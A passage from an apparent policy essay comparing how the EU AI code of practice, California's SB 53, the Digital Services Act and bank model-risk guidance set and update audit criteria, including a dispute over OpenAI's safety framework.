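The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary but is a recognised way to meet binding duties in the AI Act. Companies that sign it must consider four dangers: loss of control over the model, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must bring in independent evaluators unless the model is as safe as one already assessed or they can't find anyone qualified. Each company decides how much risk is acceptable but must justify its decision to the AI Office.

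California does not require outside audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill in 2024 that would have required them. SB 53, which he signed a year later, instead makes a company follow whatever framework it publishes, so the company largely writes its own criterion, as with the White House accord. The law also bans materially misleading statements about the framework. A company can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

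An early dispute over SB 53 was about what one such framework required. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only when such a model could also act autonomously for long periods, and acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous. An outside group could make this accusation only because the law had made the framework public and binding. But because the wording was ambiguous, an attorney general trying to settle the dispute would have to work out what OpenAI had meant.

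### Which rules learn from their findings?

In the hiring example of the last section, the regulator added a test for age after an auditor discovered a problem with one company's tool. The laws differ in how easily that could happen:

| Rules | Who can change the criteria | How findings could reach them |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | The Commission, through guidelines | Companies publish assessments and audits, and the board of regulators reviews them every year |
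| AI Act | Standards bodies and the Commission | Makers monitor their systems after sale and report serious incidents to authorities |
| California's privacy rules | The privacy agency | The agency can request full assessments, but no auditor tests them |
| Bank guidance | Validators for a single model, regulators for the guidance | Validators report to the bank, and examiners see the results |
| Frontier frameworks | Mostly the companies themselves | The AI Office reviews the European code, and California reviews its definitions every year |

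Banks have the shortest route from finding a fault to fixing it. A validator who finds one can have the developers change the model, explain the change and submit the model for another test. However, banks don't have to tell each other about the faults they find, and the regulators took 15 years to replace their general guidance.

The Digital Services Act comes closest to doing this in public. Auditors had struggled with the vague duty to protect minors. The Commission then issued guidelines, which companies and auditors began to use. It isn't clear that the audits prompted the guidelines, since protecting children online was already a political priority. The audits now also cover commitments made under the act's codes of conduct on hate speech and disinformation.

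For most other systemic risks, the same documents accumulate every year without producing a benchmark. Better criteria don't guarantee better conduct either, as Pornhub's refusal to check ages shows.
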